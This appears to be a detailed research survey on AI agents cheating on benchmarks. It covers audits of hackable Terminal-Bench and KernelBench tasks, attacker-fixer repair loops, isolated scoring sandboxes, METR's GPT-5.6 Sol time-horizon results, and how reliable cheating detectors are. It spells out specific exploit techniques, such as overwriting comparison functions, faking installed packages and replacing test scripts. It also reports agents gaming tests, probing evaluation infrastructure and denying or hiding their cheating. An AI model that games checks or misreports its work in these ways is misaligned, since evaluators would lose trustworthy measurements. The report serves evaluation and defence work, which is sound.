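The cheating runs came from an audit of 1,860 tasks in five collections: the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. The auditors told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task without doing it, and did not show them the scoring code. An LLM judge then separated exploits from honest solutions. People checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had found an exploit and agreed with it every time.

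In their October paper, Zeng and colleagues report that 409 of the 1,860 environments (22%) were hackable, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%). The June paper gave much lower figures for the same audit: 323 of 1,968 (16%) overall and 13 of 89 (15%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The totals differ because the collections share 108 tasks, which the October paper counts only once. Neither paper explains why the number of hackable environments rose, so the 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. New attacks probably don't explain the increase, because both papers report 3,632 successful exploits. Both also count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, so the whole increase is in the Terminal-Bench family. The researchers may have changed how they assign exploits to tasks or which tasks they count as confirmed.

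The audit shows what agents can do when asked to cheat, but not how often they cheat unasked. Even when asked, agents solved the task honestly in a quarter of all passing runs and in nearly half of Claude Opus 4.6's.

In 62% of the successful exploits, the agent's program passed the tests without containing any real logic. One task asked for a script that diagnoses hard disks from their status data. The test files had names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so the agent wrote a script that ignored the data and read the names. In another task, the agent had to make a service wait for a disk before starting. It added the required line as a comment, which has no effect, and the test passed because it only searched for the text. Moving the scoring function to another container would not have stopped either exploit. Only 12% of the exploits replaced system programs or standard libraries,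 which isolation can stop.

A single task can also have several unrelated weaknesses. In one SETA task, a server has to take screenshots of a website at three screen sizes. It has no monitor, so the agent must install a virtual display, and the tests check that a standard command lists all three sizes. The auditors' agents found three ways to pass without a working display:

- They built empty software packages with the right names, which the system then listed as installed.
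- They started a dummy process whose name looked like that of the display program.
- They replaced the command itself with a script that printed the three sizes.

Checking that the command was genuine would stop only the last of these exploits. A better test would take a screenshot at each size and examine it, but a designer who had seen only one exploit might not realise that the test needed replacing.

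### One model attacks, one repairs and one works honestly

Blocking one exploit often leaves others open, so Zhong and colleagues attack each repaired version again. Their hacker-fixer loop assigns language models three roles and works on a task as follows.

1. Before the loop starts, a solver attempts the task honestly, up to four times. If it never succeeds, the researchers leave the task out, because they could not tell whether a later repair had broken it.
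2. An attacker tries to pass the tests without doing the task. It has three attempts per round, and before each new one it reads a summary of why the earlier ones failed.
3. If an attack succeeds, a fixer reads a summary of it and edits the tests or the sandbox to block it. The fixer cannot change the task's instructions or the reference solution. It can also report that the attacker in fact solved the task honestly.
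4. The solver attempts the repaired task. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair and the next round begins. If it fails, the loop discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop ends after ten rounds of attack, or earlier if the attacker fails three times in one round. Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by writing tests that nobody can pass.

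In the June study, Gemini 3 Flash both searched for exploits and repaired the tasks. The researchers then tested the repaired tasks with stronger models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see whether today's models can prepare benchmarks for more capable models that benchmark designers can't yet test against.

Zhong and colleagues let their attacker read the scoring code so that it could find exploits a weaker attacker would miss. With the code, the attacker can target particular checks instead of guessing what they are. On KernelBench, for example, only attackers with the code found the exploit that slowed the reference program. Agents in ordinary runs do not normally have this access, but a repair closes a weakness however someone discovers it. Zhong and colleagues remove the attacker's access for the last two rounds to check that the repaired task also withstands an attacker that cannot read the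 code.

The fixers share repairs through a common store. When a fixer finds a defence that would help other tasks, such as a protected clock, it adds the change to the store, leaving out anything specific to its own task. Fixers on other tasks then adapt the change to their own scoring code. After a task imports repairs, an attack must be run on it in the next round, so that its fixer can't keep copying repairs without any testing.

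On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 changes to the store. The final scoring function for the first task, multiplying square matrices, contained code from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

The store can also spread mistakes. One shared defence, described earlier, rejected legitimate kernels that used PyTorch's load_inline function. In the eleventh round, the fixer on the matrix task tested the defence with a load_inline kernel, saw that the defence rejected it, and narrowed the defence. Gemini's legitimate pass rate rose from zero to 94%. The fixer then imported the strict version again from tasks where nobody had run this test, and the rate returned to zero.

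### Results from June

Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploits that other researchers had published for KernelBench and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. On the original scoring function, 62% of 133 attempts succeeded. None succeeded on the final version, in which the researchers had relaxed the two over-strict defences. The success rate of attacks without hints also fell to zero, from 76% for Gemini and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7.

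These zeros come from a single task. KernelBench's simplest tasks all share one scoring function, so the result probably holds for most of them, but not necessarily for those with predictable answers. The attackers wrote their submissions only once, and the researchers scored them against each version. The paper points out that an attacker who cannot see the scoring function would have no reason to submit anything different, but nobody had yet tried to break the final version specifically.

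Relaxing the strict defences in the later rounds did not make them worse at blocking exploits, but relaxing them earlier would have. After the fifth round, the unrelaxed version let through 5% of the known exploits and the relaxed version let through 41%. At that point the loop was still blocking many exploits with checks that also blocked honest work, and it took three more rounds to find defences that blocked the exploits but allowed honest work.

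The results on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench were more modest. Gemini's exploit success rate without hints fell from 39% to 17%. For eight known exploits that people had devised, it fell from 50% to 39%. The legitimate pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%, so the loop made the tasks harder for honest agents. Gemini 3 Flash had confirmed that each accepted repair still allowed some honest solution, but one successful attempt cannot show that other good solutions pass.

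The researchers repeated both experiments without access to the scoring code or without the shared store. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with known exploits. The Terminal-Bench figure for the original tasks combines several runs, so it differs slightly from the 50% above.

| Version of the loop | KernelBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 62% | 51.6% |
| Neither access nor sharing | 52% | not given |
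| Sharing only | 6% | 56.2% |
| Access only | 2% | 45.9% |
| Both | 0% | 39.5% |

On KernelBench, either measure was nearly enough by itself. On Terminal-Bench, sharing repairs without access to the code seems to have made known exploits slightly more successful. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attackers who couldn't see the code never tried to replace the programs that the tests call, so the fixers left those programs unprotected. The repairs also added scripts to the scoring process, which gave such exploits more to interfere with.

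The most effective of the eight known exploits left a program running in the background to replace the test script when it arrived. The fixer reduced the exploit's success rate only from 87% to 73%. It had few ways to block the exploit because the tests ran in the agent's container with the agent's permissions.

### Moving the scoring function to another sandbox

In May 2026 Harbor (2026), the software that runs Terminal-Bench, added an option to score a task in a separate sandbox. Harbor copies across only the files that the task's designer lists and leaves everything else behind, including background programs. The disadvantage is that the tests cannot examine a running process. If a task asks for a working server, the agent has to save whatever the tests need as a file.

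Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 harder tasks, scores every run this way. Its reviewers also run an agent that tries to cheat on each proposed task. The separate sandbox lets the team keep the agent's files and rescore them when someone repairs the tests. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a change to the middle version number, such as from 4.0 to 4.1, means that the team has changed the tests, perhaps to remove an exploit, and that old runs need rescoring but not rerunning. Rescoring can turn a false pass into a failure, but only a new run can show whether the agent would have solved the task without the exploit.

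Zeng and colleagues begin their version of the loop by automatically moving existing tasks to separate sandboxes. They run the reference solution in a throwaway container and compare the files before and after. The list of files allowed into the scoring sandbox includes everything the solution created or changed, along with any paths that appear in the tests. This first list is broad, usually including the agent's whole working folder, so that honest solutions don't fail because a file is missing.

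This list is part of the trust boundary. If it includes a program or library that the tests use, Harbor will copy the agent's altered version into the scoring sandbox, and the separation will provide no protection. Zeng and colleagues therefore let the fixer edit both the list and the tests.

They also replaced the single honest attempt with stricter checks. A repair has to pass all of the following before the loop accepts it:

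- **Patch review.** A language model compares the old and new versions and rejects a repair that removes a meaningful check without replacing it, hides the tests or demands more precision than the benchmark does.
- **Replay.** The loop scores a collection of known honest solutions again, and every one has to pass.
- **Fresh solve.** A model attempts the task from the original instructions, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. If it passes, its solution joins the collection for later replays.

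The replay and the fresh solve catch different mistakes. In one task, the agent has to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer cut the list of files allowed in the scoring sandbox down to those it expected a solution to contain, and all 11 known solutions still passed the replay. The fresh solver then wrote a program that kept part of its code in a file that wasn't on the list, so the program failed in the sandbox and the loop rejected the repair. On its next attempt, the fixer added the file and kept its new checks against cheating.

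### Opus 5 against repairs by a weaker model

In the October study, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, attacked and repaired the Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the repaired tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it got full marks and Sol, acting as judge, confirmed that it was an exploit. The table gives the results for Opus 5 on 102 tasks, with three attempts per task under each condition.

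| Opus 5's instructions | Original task | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, with no further help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat, with descriptions of eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat, with the scoring code and file list | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most known exploits, because they tamper with programs in the agent's sandbox that the scoring function no longer uses. Opus did worse with the descriptions than without them, probably because it spent its effort on methods that no longer worked.

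Separation gave almost no protection against an attacker who could read the scoring code, because such an attacker can see what the tests fail to check and does not need to tamper with the sandbox. The loop lowered the attack success rate by a third, but at least one of Opus's three attempts still succeeded on 72% of the tasks.

This condition could arise on Terminal-Bench because the benchmark is public and gives its agents internet access, so an agent could look up a task's tests as easily as its solution. Zhong and colleagues had argued that an agent in an evaluation never sees the scoring code, which would make the condition unrealistically severe. Their argument holds for a private benchmark, but the 63.1% is relevant to anyone who uses a public one without restricting the network.

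The legitimate pass rate fell by about two percentage points. Each figure is based on roughly 300 attempts, so the drop could be due to chance, or the real drop could be as large as six points. Either way, October's repairs seem to have hurt honest agents less than June's, which lowered the rate by 11 points. The studies used different tasks and models, so the extra checks may not explain all of the improvement.

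The other two attackers also succeeded less often. Without help, Sol's success rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8% and Gemini's from 23.2% to 8.2%. With the scoring code, Sol's rate fell from 82.4% to 49.3% and Gemini's from 83.3% to 40.2%. These rates come only from tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so they do not show how vulnerable Terminal-Bench is as a whole.

Zeng and colleagues obtained similar results with Opus on two other benchmarks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, where the somewhat larger GPT-5.6 Terra did the repairs, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 93.1% to zero. Nearly all of this drop came from separation, which on KernelBench included timing the kernel from outside its process. But when Opus had the scoring code, it still succeeded in 81.1% of its attempts. The zero success rate for known exploits in the June test therefore did not mean that KernelBench was safe,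 because the attackers in that test had never seen the repaired code.

On 155 SETA tasks, the repairs cut the success rate of unaided attacks from 90.1% to 35.1%, and of attacks with access to the scoring code from 98.9% to 74.2%. They also lowered legitimate pass rates more clearly here, from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini and from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus.

Across the three benchmarks, Opus could initially exploit 295 tasks without help. After the loop, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. A weaker model can thus protect many tasks against a stronger one. Model usage cost an average of $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench.

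### One Astropy task through its repairs

One Terminal-Bench task, taken from SWE-bench, asks the agent to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Astropy lets users combine simple mathematical models into compound ones, and a function works out which outputs of the compound model depend on which inputs. The function gives wrong answers when one compound model contains another.

Separation moved the scoring to a fresh container but copied the agent's whole working folder there, including test files. An attacker could therefore submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer limited the copying to the one file that a solution needs to change, and added tests that the agent could not replace.

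The new tests used a NumPy function to compare numbers. The attacker's file, which the tests had to load, replaced this function with one that did nothing, so no comparison could fail. When the fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker's code examined the program that had called it, found the new function and overwrote that too. The fixer then wrote the comparisons directly into the tests, which left no separate function to replace.

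After that, the attacker stopped interfering with the comparison. Instead, it produced the expected answers for the specific test cases, made the program skip tests, and ended it before the tests had finished. The fixer responded by calculating the correct answers independently and requiring evidence that every test had run.

Opus 5 later attacked the final version three times with access to the scoring code and failed each time. Three attempts is a small sample, but the same model succeeded in all three attempts against a version that Luna had repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand. That version had also gained new tests, but it still used NumPy's comparison function. This weakness was discovered only when an attacker targeted the repaired tests.

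A different design might have made several of these rounds unnecessary. The attacks on the comparison worked because the agent's code ran in the same process as the tests, even though both were now in a separate container. A design like SplitBench's, which sends only the outputs to an outside program for comparison, would have prevented these attacks, though it would not have stopped code that produced answers for known test cases.

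### What each part of the loop adds

Zeng and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench experiment with one component missing at a time. The results are again for Opus 5.

| Version of the loop | Attacks without help | Attacks with scoring code | Legitimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Luna attacks without seeing the code | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixer cannot edit the file list | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
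| No separate sandbox | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| No replay | 9.5% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| No fresh solve | 9.8% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
| No patch review | 13.7% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| None of these three checks | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

When Luna attacked without seeing the code, the loop added almost no protection beyond separation. Opus's unaided success rate was 25.8%, compared with 30.1% before any repairs. Access to the code therefore explains much of how a weaker model can protect a task against a stronger one.

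Without a separate sandbox, the scoring function ran in a container the agent controlled. Fifteen rounds of the repair loop halved the rate of unaided attacks, but the eight known exploits still worked in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for the complete version. This supports the BenchJack study's argument that some flaws need a redesign. The comparison is also cleaner than BenchJack's, because both versions went through the same loop.

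Attacks succeeded least often when all three checks on the fixer were switched off, but the legitimate pass rate dropped to 71.2%. Most of the drop occurred in the first two rounds, which brought the rate down to 74.8%. A researcher who measured only attack success would have chosen this version.

Leaving out any one check changed the legitimate pass rate by less than four points, so the checks partly duplicate one another. Leaving out replay made the largest difference. Leaving out patch review appeared to raise the rate slightly. This may be chance, but an honest agent is also more likely to pass if the fixer has weakened the tests. Because the legitimate pass rate can rise when tests become either fairer or easier, a reviewer has to look at what changed.

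The researchers also tested whether repeated rounds work better than a single repair. They gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and had the fixer address them all at once. With the same checks in place, Opus then succeeded in 83.3% of its attempts with the scoring code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The single repair cost $0.24 per task, about a sixth of what the full loop cost, so some of the loop's advantage may come from spending more rather than from attacking each new version.

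Later rounds brought smaller gains. Opus's unaided success rate fell from 30.1% to 13.1% in the first five rounds and only to 12.1% in the next ten. The success rate of an attacker with the scoring code kept falling, from 72.9% after five rounds to 63.1% after fifteen. A designer who can keep the tests secret could stop after five rounds and save most of the cost.

### Exploits and tasks beyond the loop's reach

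The loop repairs only the exploits its attacker finds, so a final verdict of "robust" means only that one particular model found no more within its budget. In the KernelBench task on averages described earlier, Terra failed three times in a row after the fifth repair, and the loop marked the task robust. Opus then found another exploit. It did the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work, so the tool that measured GPU time recorded a very fast kernel.

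Zhong and colleagues consider this less serious when the attacker and the agents under test belong to the same generation, because they tend to find the same exploits. The loop would then have to run again for each new generation. The Terminal-Bench project has already adopted an early version of it to audit tasks. People can still find exploits that the models miss, as June's results with the eight human-devised exploits showed.

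Repairs can also make a task reject valid solutions. In one task from the June study, the agent must debug a program for logistic regression, a common statistical method. Attackers had passed by setting a flag that falsely reported success, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with those of the reference solution. The test caught the false flag, but it also failed agents that had fixed the program and added regularisation, a standard technique that changes those calculations. The October version's larger collection of honest solutions makes such mistakes less likely, but it cannot include every good solution. Zeng and colleagues tell the fixer to test what a program does instead of how it is written, which helps only if the fixer knows which differences matter.

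Tests cannot verify some task requirements. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to delete a file securely by overwriting it several times, so that nobody can recover the contents. The tests have no access to the disk underlying the container, so no change to them could distinguish secure deletion from ordinary deletion. The designers would have to give the scoring function access to the disk, or record the agent's commands somewhere the agent cannot alter and score those instead.

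## GPT-5.6 Sol: finding and counting runs that cheated

Even a hardened benchmark may accept some exploits, so evaluators also have to find the runs that cheated and decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose main result was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating runs.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

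These hours are a time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

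If *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With a horizon of two hours and *k* = 1, an agent should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. It averages over uneven results. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

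The tasks come mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench, the two sets on which METR had caught o3 cheating. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed some tasks, in part because they were easy to reward hack. But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The results also become more sensitive to the analysis as models pass more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

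### One model, three time horizons

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using a strategy the task disallows. By this definition, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

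METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. It is also below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview. The last estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the upper end of the middle estimate's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of it.

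METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

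### What each counting rule assumes

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It passes honestly in four runs, passes by cheating in three and fails in three. Each way of counting the cheating runs depends on a different assumption about how the agent would have done in those runs without cheating.

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | Assumption about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
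| Failures | 4/10 = 40% | All three would have failed |
| Left out | 4/7 = 57% | They would have succeeded as often as the other seven runs |
| Successes | 7/10 = 70% | All three would have succeeded |

If a share *q* of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly, the success rate without cheating is (4 + 3*q*)/10. That rate can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and the transcripts alone rarely show where it falls.

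Leaving out the runs that cheated is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to the agent's chance of success. If an agent cheats when it is stuck, it would have failed more of those runs than the others, so 57% is too high. If it cheats to save effort, it may have been able to do the work, so 57% could be too low. Both happen. Thaman found that all 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the same tasks, which suggests that agents sometimes cheat to avoid work they find difficult. In Cursor's study, however, Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it copied. With *q* = 0.75, the success rate in the example would be about 63%.

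If an agent cheats in every run of a task, leaving those runs out also removes the task from the score. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is one reason the middle estimate for Sol is so uncertain. Leaving out failed attempts to cheat as well would raise the success rate. If one of the three failures in the example was such an attempt, the rate would rise from 57% to 67%.

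A time horizon magnifies these differences. Suppose that an agent succeeds honestly on 80% of one-hour tasks, and that the ten runs above are typical of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the two success rates gives the following horizons:

- 8.5 hours if cheating runs count as failures
- 33 hours if the evaluator leaves them out
- about 1,250 hours if they count as successes

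In the last case, success falls only from 80% to 70% as tasks become 16 times as long. The curve is almost flat, so it reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond any task in the set. METR's estimates for Sol spread in a similar way, and METR's set has too few of the longest tasks to show where the curve would fall.

METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring how often the agent delivers honest work, but it gives only a minimum estimate of the agent's ability. That matters when evaluators use the result to decide whether a model is dangerous, because underestimating its ability is then a more serious error than overestimating it. METR reported all three estimates, which at least shows how much the result depends on the rule.

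Rerunning the tasks without the exploit, as Cursor did, gives a better estimate of ability than any of the three rules. CAISI cites a simpler example from Scale AI, which caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. Blocking access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

### Cheating on METR's longest tasks

Sol was an extreme case, but METR had already found a good deal of cheating on long tasks. In February and March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If half of all runs on such tasks appeared to succeed, no more than 42% of all runs would have succeeded without cheating.

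This percentage is a share of successes, so it is not directly comparable with the 30% that METR reported for o3 on RE-Bench, which is a share of all runs and includes failed attempts. In the example with ten runs, the agent cheated in 30% of its runs but 43% of its successes.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* adds that the evaluations produced more than 100 solutions METR judged to be cheating, and probably more attempts that failed. METR published 18 of the most interesting cases, along with 26 incidents from other sources. In 25 of these 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its limits and tried to deceive someone. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the collection contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

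Better design can reduce the number of long runs that evaluators have to reclassify. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* presents a benchmark, developed with METR, in which an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program any number of times, read the documentation and study some example tests. The 25 programs include interpreters and data compression tools. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

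The obvious ways to cheat on such a task are to pass off the original program as one's own, store its outputs in a table, or interfere with the scoring. Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox that does not contain the original program and runs it there on a set of tests. On average, the agent has not seen 34% of these tests. Epoch AI records the outputs and compares them with the correct ones outside the sandbox. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current version.

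This doesn't rule out help from memory, because the programs are open source and the training data probably included much of their code. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they did not seem to have memorised and failed on others they did seem to have memorised, so memory probably does not explain most of the results. The scoring is also strict, so the best versions of gotree officially failed despite passing 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

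### How evaluators review transcripts

If a benchmark can't exclude cheating this thoroughly, someone has to look for it in the transcripts. METR used LLM judges and human reviewers for this in 2025. It now flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs before METR changes any score.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a similar AI-assisted search of CAISI's past evaluation logs. The table gives lower bounds on the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful result.

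| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

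The CVE-Bench rate is at least 16 times as high as any other. A general method for crashing servers presumably worked on many of its tasks, so a single gap in the scoring could affect them all. An evaluator who finds such a pattern can repair the check and rerun the tasks, which is more useful than changing individual scores. Hamin and Edelman also recommend that benchmark designers agree on what agents may do. Otherwise, one evaluator may penalise a web search that another allows.

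In July 2026 AISI reported on its own cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system. An LLM judge labelled both whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

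One task was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The agent kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system. AISI also has people review the transcripts behind the capability results it publishes. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but its reviewers may not have recognised every case.

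Reviewers need rules for what to count, and *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the scoring code.

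Cole and colleagues count a run as containing an exploit attempt only if the agent acted on the exploit and its purpose is clear from the commands themselves. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed still count. Using public methods and code is allowed. They record ambiguous shortcuts, searches for the benchmark and false claims of success separately. They also left out 11 borderline cases, such as an agent that measured its progress with an edited copy of a checking program, but published the list so others can apply a different rule.

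The audit found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Adding the 11 borderline cases would raise this to 1.7%. In ten of the 38, the agent was asked to write a program that converts drawings into three-dimensional models, but its program returned stored copies of the public examples. Cole and colleagues call these ten the least clear-cut cases, and excluding them lowers the rate to 1.0%.

Cole and colleagues set a run's score to zero, meaning no improvement on the starting solution, only if the exploit was part of the work the agent submitted. This happened in eight runs that would otherwise have earned some reward. Six of them used the stored examples, and in the other two the agent had kept working memory outside the permitted folder. PostTrainBench similarly gives a flagged run the score the model had before the agent trained it.

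Changing the eight scores did not change the ranking and lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The counting rule mattered much less here than for Sol, partly because most exploits had failed. The scoring function ran separately with clean copies of its code, and no attempt to tamper with it raised a score. The averages are also less sensitive than a time horizon. Each covers 208 runs, so one false perfect score could add only about half a point.

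### How often judges are wrong

A review can correct a score only for the cheating it finds. Suppose 1,000 runs have the same proportions as the earlier example, with 400 honest successes, 300 successes by cheating and 300 failures. A judge that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest successes will miss 60 cheating runs and flag 20 honest ones. If flagged runs count as failures, the measured success rate is 44%, compared with a true rate of 40%. If people then check the flagged runs and restore the 20 honest ones, the measured rate rises to 46%. Checking only the flagged runs removes the false alarms but leaves the missed cases, so evaluators also need to check a sample of the runs the judge cleared.

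Many judges do worse than this. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 transcripts, 268 of which contained reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the cheating realistic and hard to spot, and three software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

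Each score averages two results, one for recognising cheating and one for recognising honest runs, and both results account for missed cases and false alarms. A coin toss would score about 50% on a set divided this evenly, so the best judge was no better than chance at classifying single transcripts. Comparing runs helped most when a group contained more honest ones, which gave the judge examples of normal work. The judges had more trouble with cheats that required understanding the purpose of the task than with cheats that were visible in the form of the code. The human reviewers did well on both kinds.

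The transcripts were artificial and deliberately difficult, but judges can also do badly on real runs. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model each run's task description, transcript and outcome, and took the majority of three verdicts. The judge missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript alone does not contain enough evidence. It shows what the agent tried, but the scoring code shows which attempts could affect the result, and the outcome record shows whether they did. Missing evidence is probably not the whole explanation, though, because a judge that only lacked information should be right about half the time. This one did worse, so it may have applied a different definition of reward hacking.

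EvilGenie's judges, by contrast, made almost no mistakes on short contest programs. Error rates vary so much with the length of the work, the type of cheating and the definition of cheating that an evaluator can't safely use another study's rate. It is better to test the judge on known cases from the evaluator's own logs, as AISI did, although known cases may be easier to detect than unknown ones.

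### Asking the model whether it cheated

AISI found that agents' answers about whether they had cheated were unreliable, although asking them would take much less work than reading their transcripts. Models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, so a denial is not necessarily a lie, but it is still no evidence that the run was honest.

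An agent can also be wrong about its results without having cheated. Cole and colleagues showed each model the logs of its own runs and asked it to predict its score on the hidden tests. All 14 models overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points.

The reasoning a model writes while it works seems more promising, and METR used it in 2025 to detect reward hacking. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote about the action that counted as cheating. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

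METR is more optimistic about monitoring written reasoning because it found that the most advanced models depend on such reasoning for hard tasks. The two findings are compatible if an agent needs to reason at length to carry out a complicated plan but not to look up an answer. Written reasoning can therefore help confirm that a run cheated, but its absence does not clear the run. In their audit, Cole and colleagues accept an agent's stated reasons as supporting evidence but never require them, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

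## Whether more capable models cheat more, and why

An agent cheats successfully only if the task has an exploitable flaw, the agent finds the flaw, it chooses to use it, and the scoring function accepts the result. A more capable model should be better at finding flaws. Whether it uses them depends largely on how its developer trained it. The other two conditions depend on the benchmark. Published comparisons of models differ in how much each of these factors affects their results, which is one reason they disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

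### Four factors behind a cheating rate

The share of runs in which an agent cheats successfully is the product of four numbers. The table gives an invented example.

| Factor | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with an exploitable flaw | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of those flaws that the agent finds | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Share of the flaws it finds that it chooses to use | 0.5 | 0.1 |
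| Share of exploits that the scoring function accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Successful cheating (product of the four) | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The newer model is one-fifth as likely to exploit a flaw it knows about, but it finds six times as many flaws, so it cheats successfully slightly more often. In a test that showed both models the same flaw, the older model would cheat 50% of the time and the newer one 10%. The ordinary benchmark measures how many false passes to expect, while the test with a visible flaw measures how likely each model is to exploit it.

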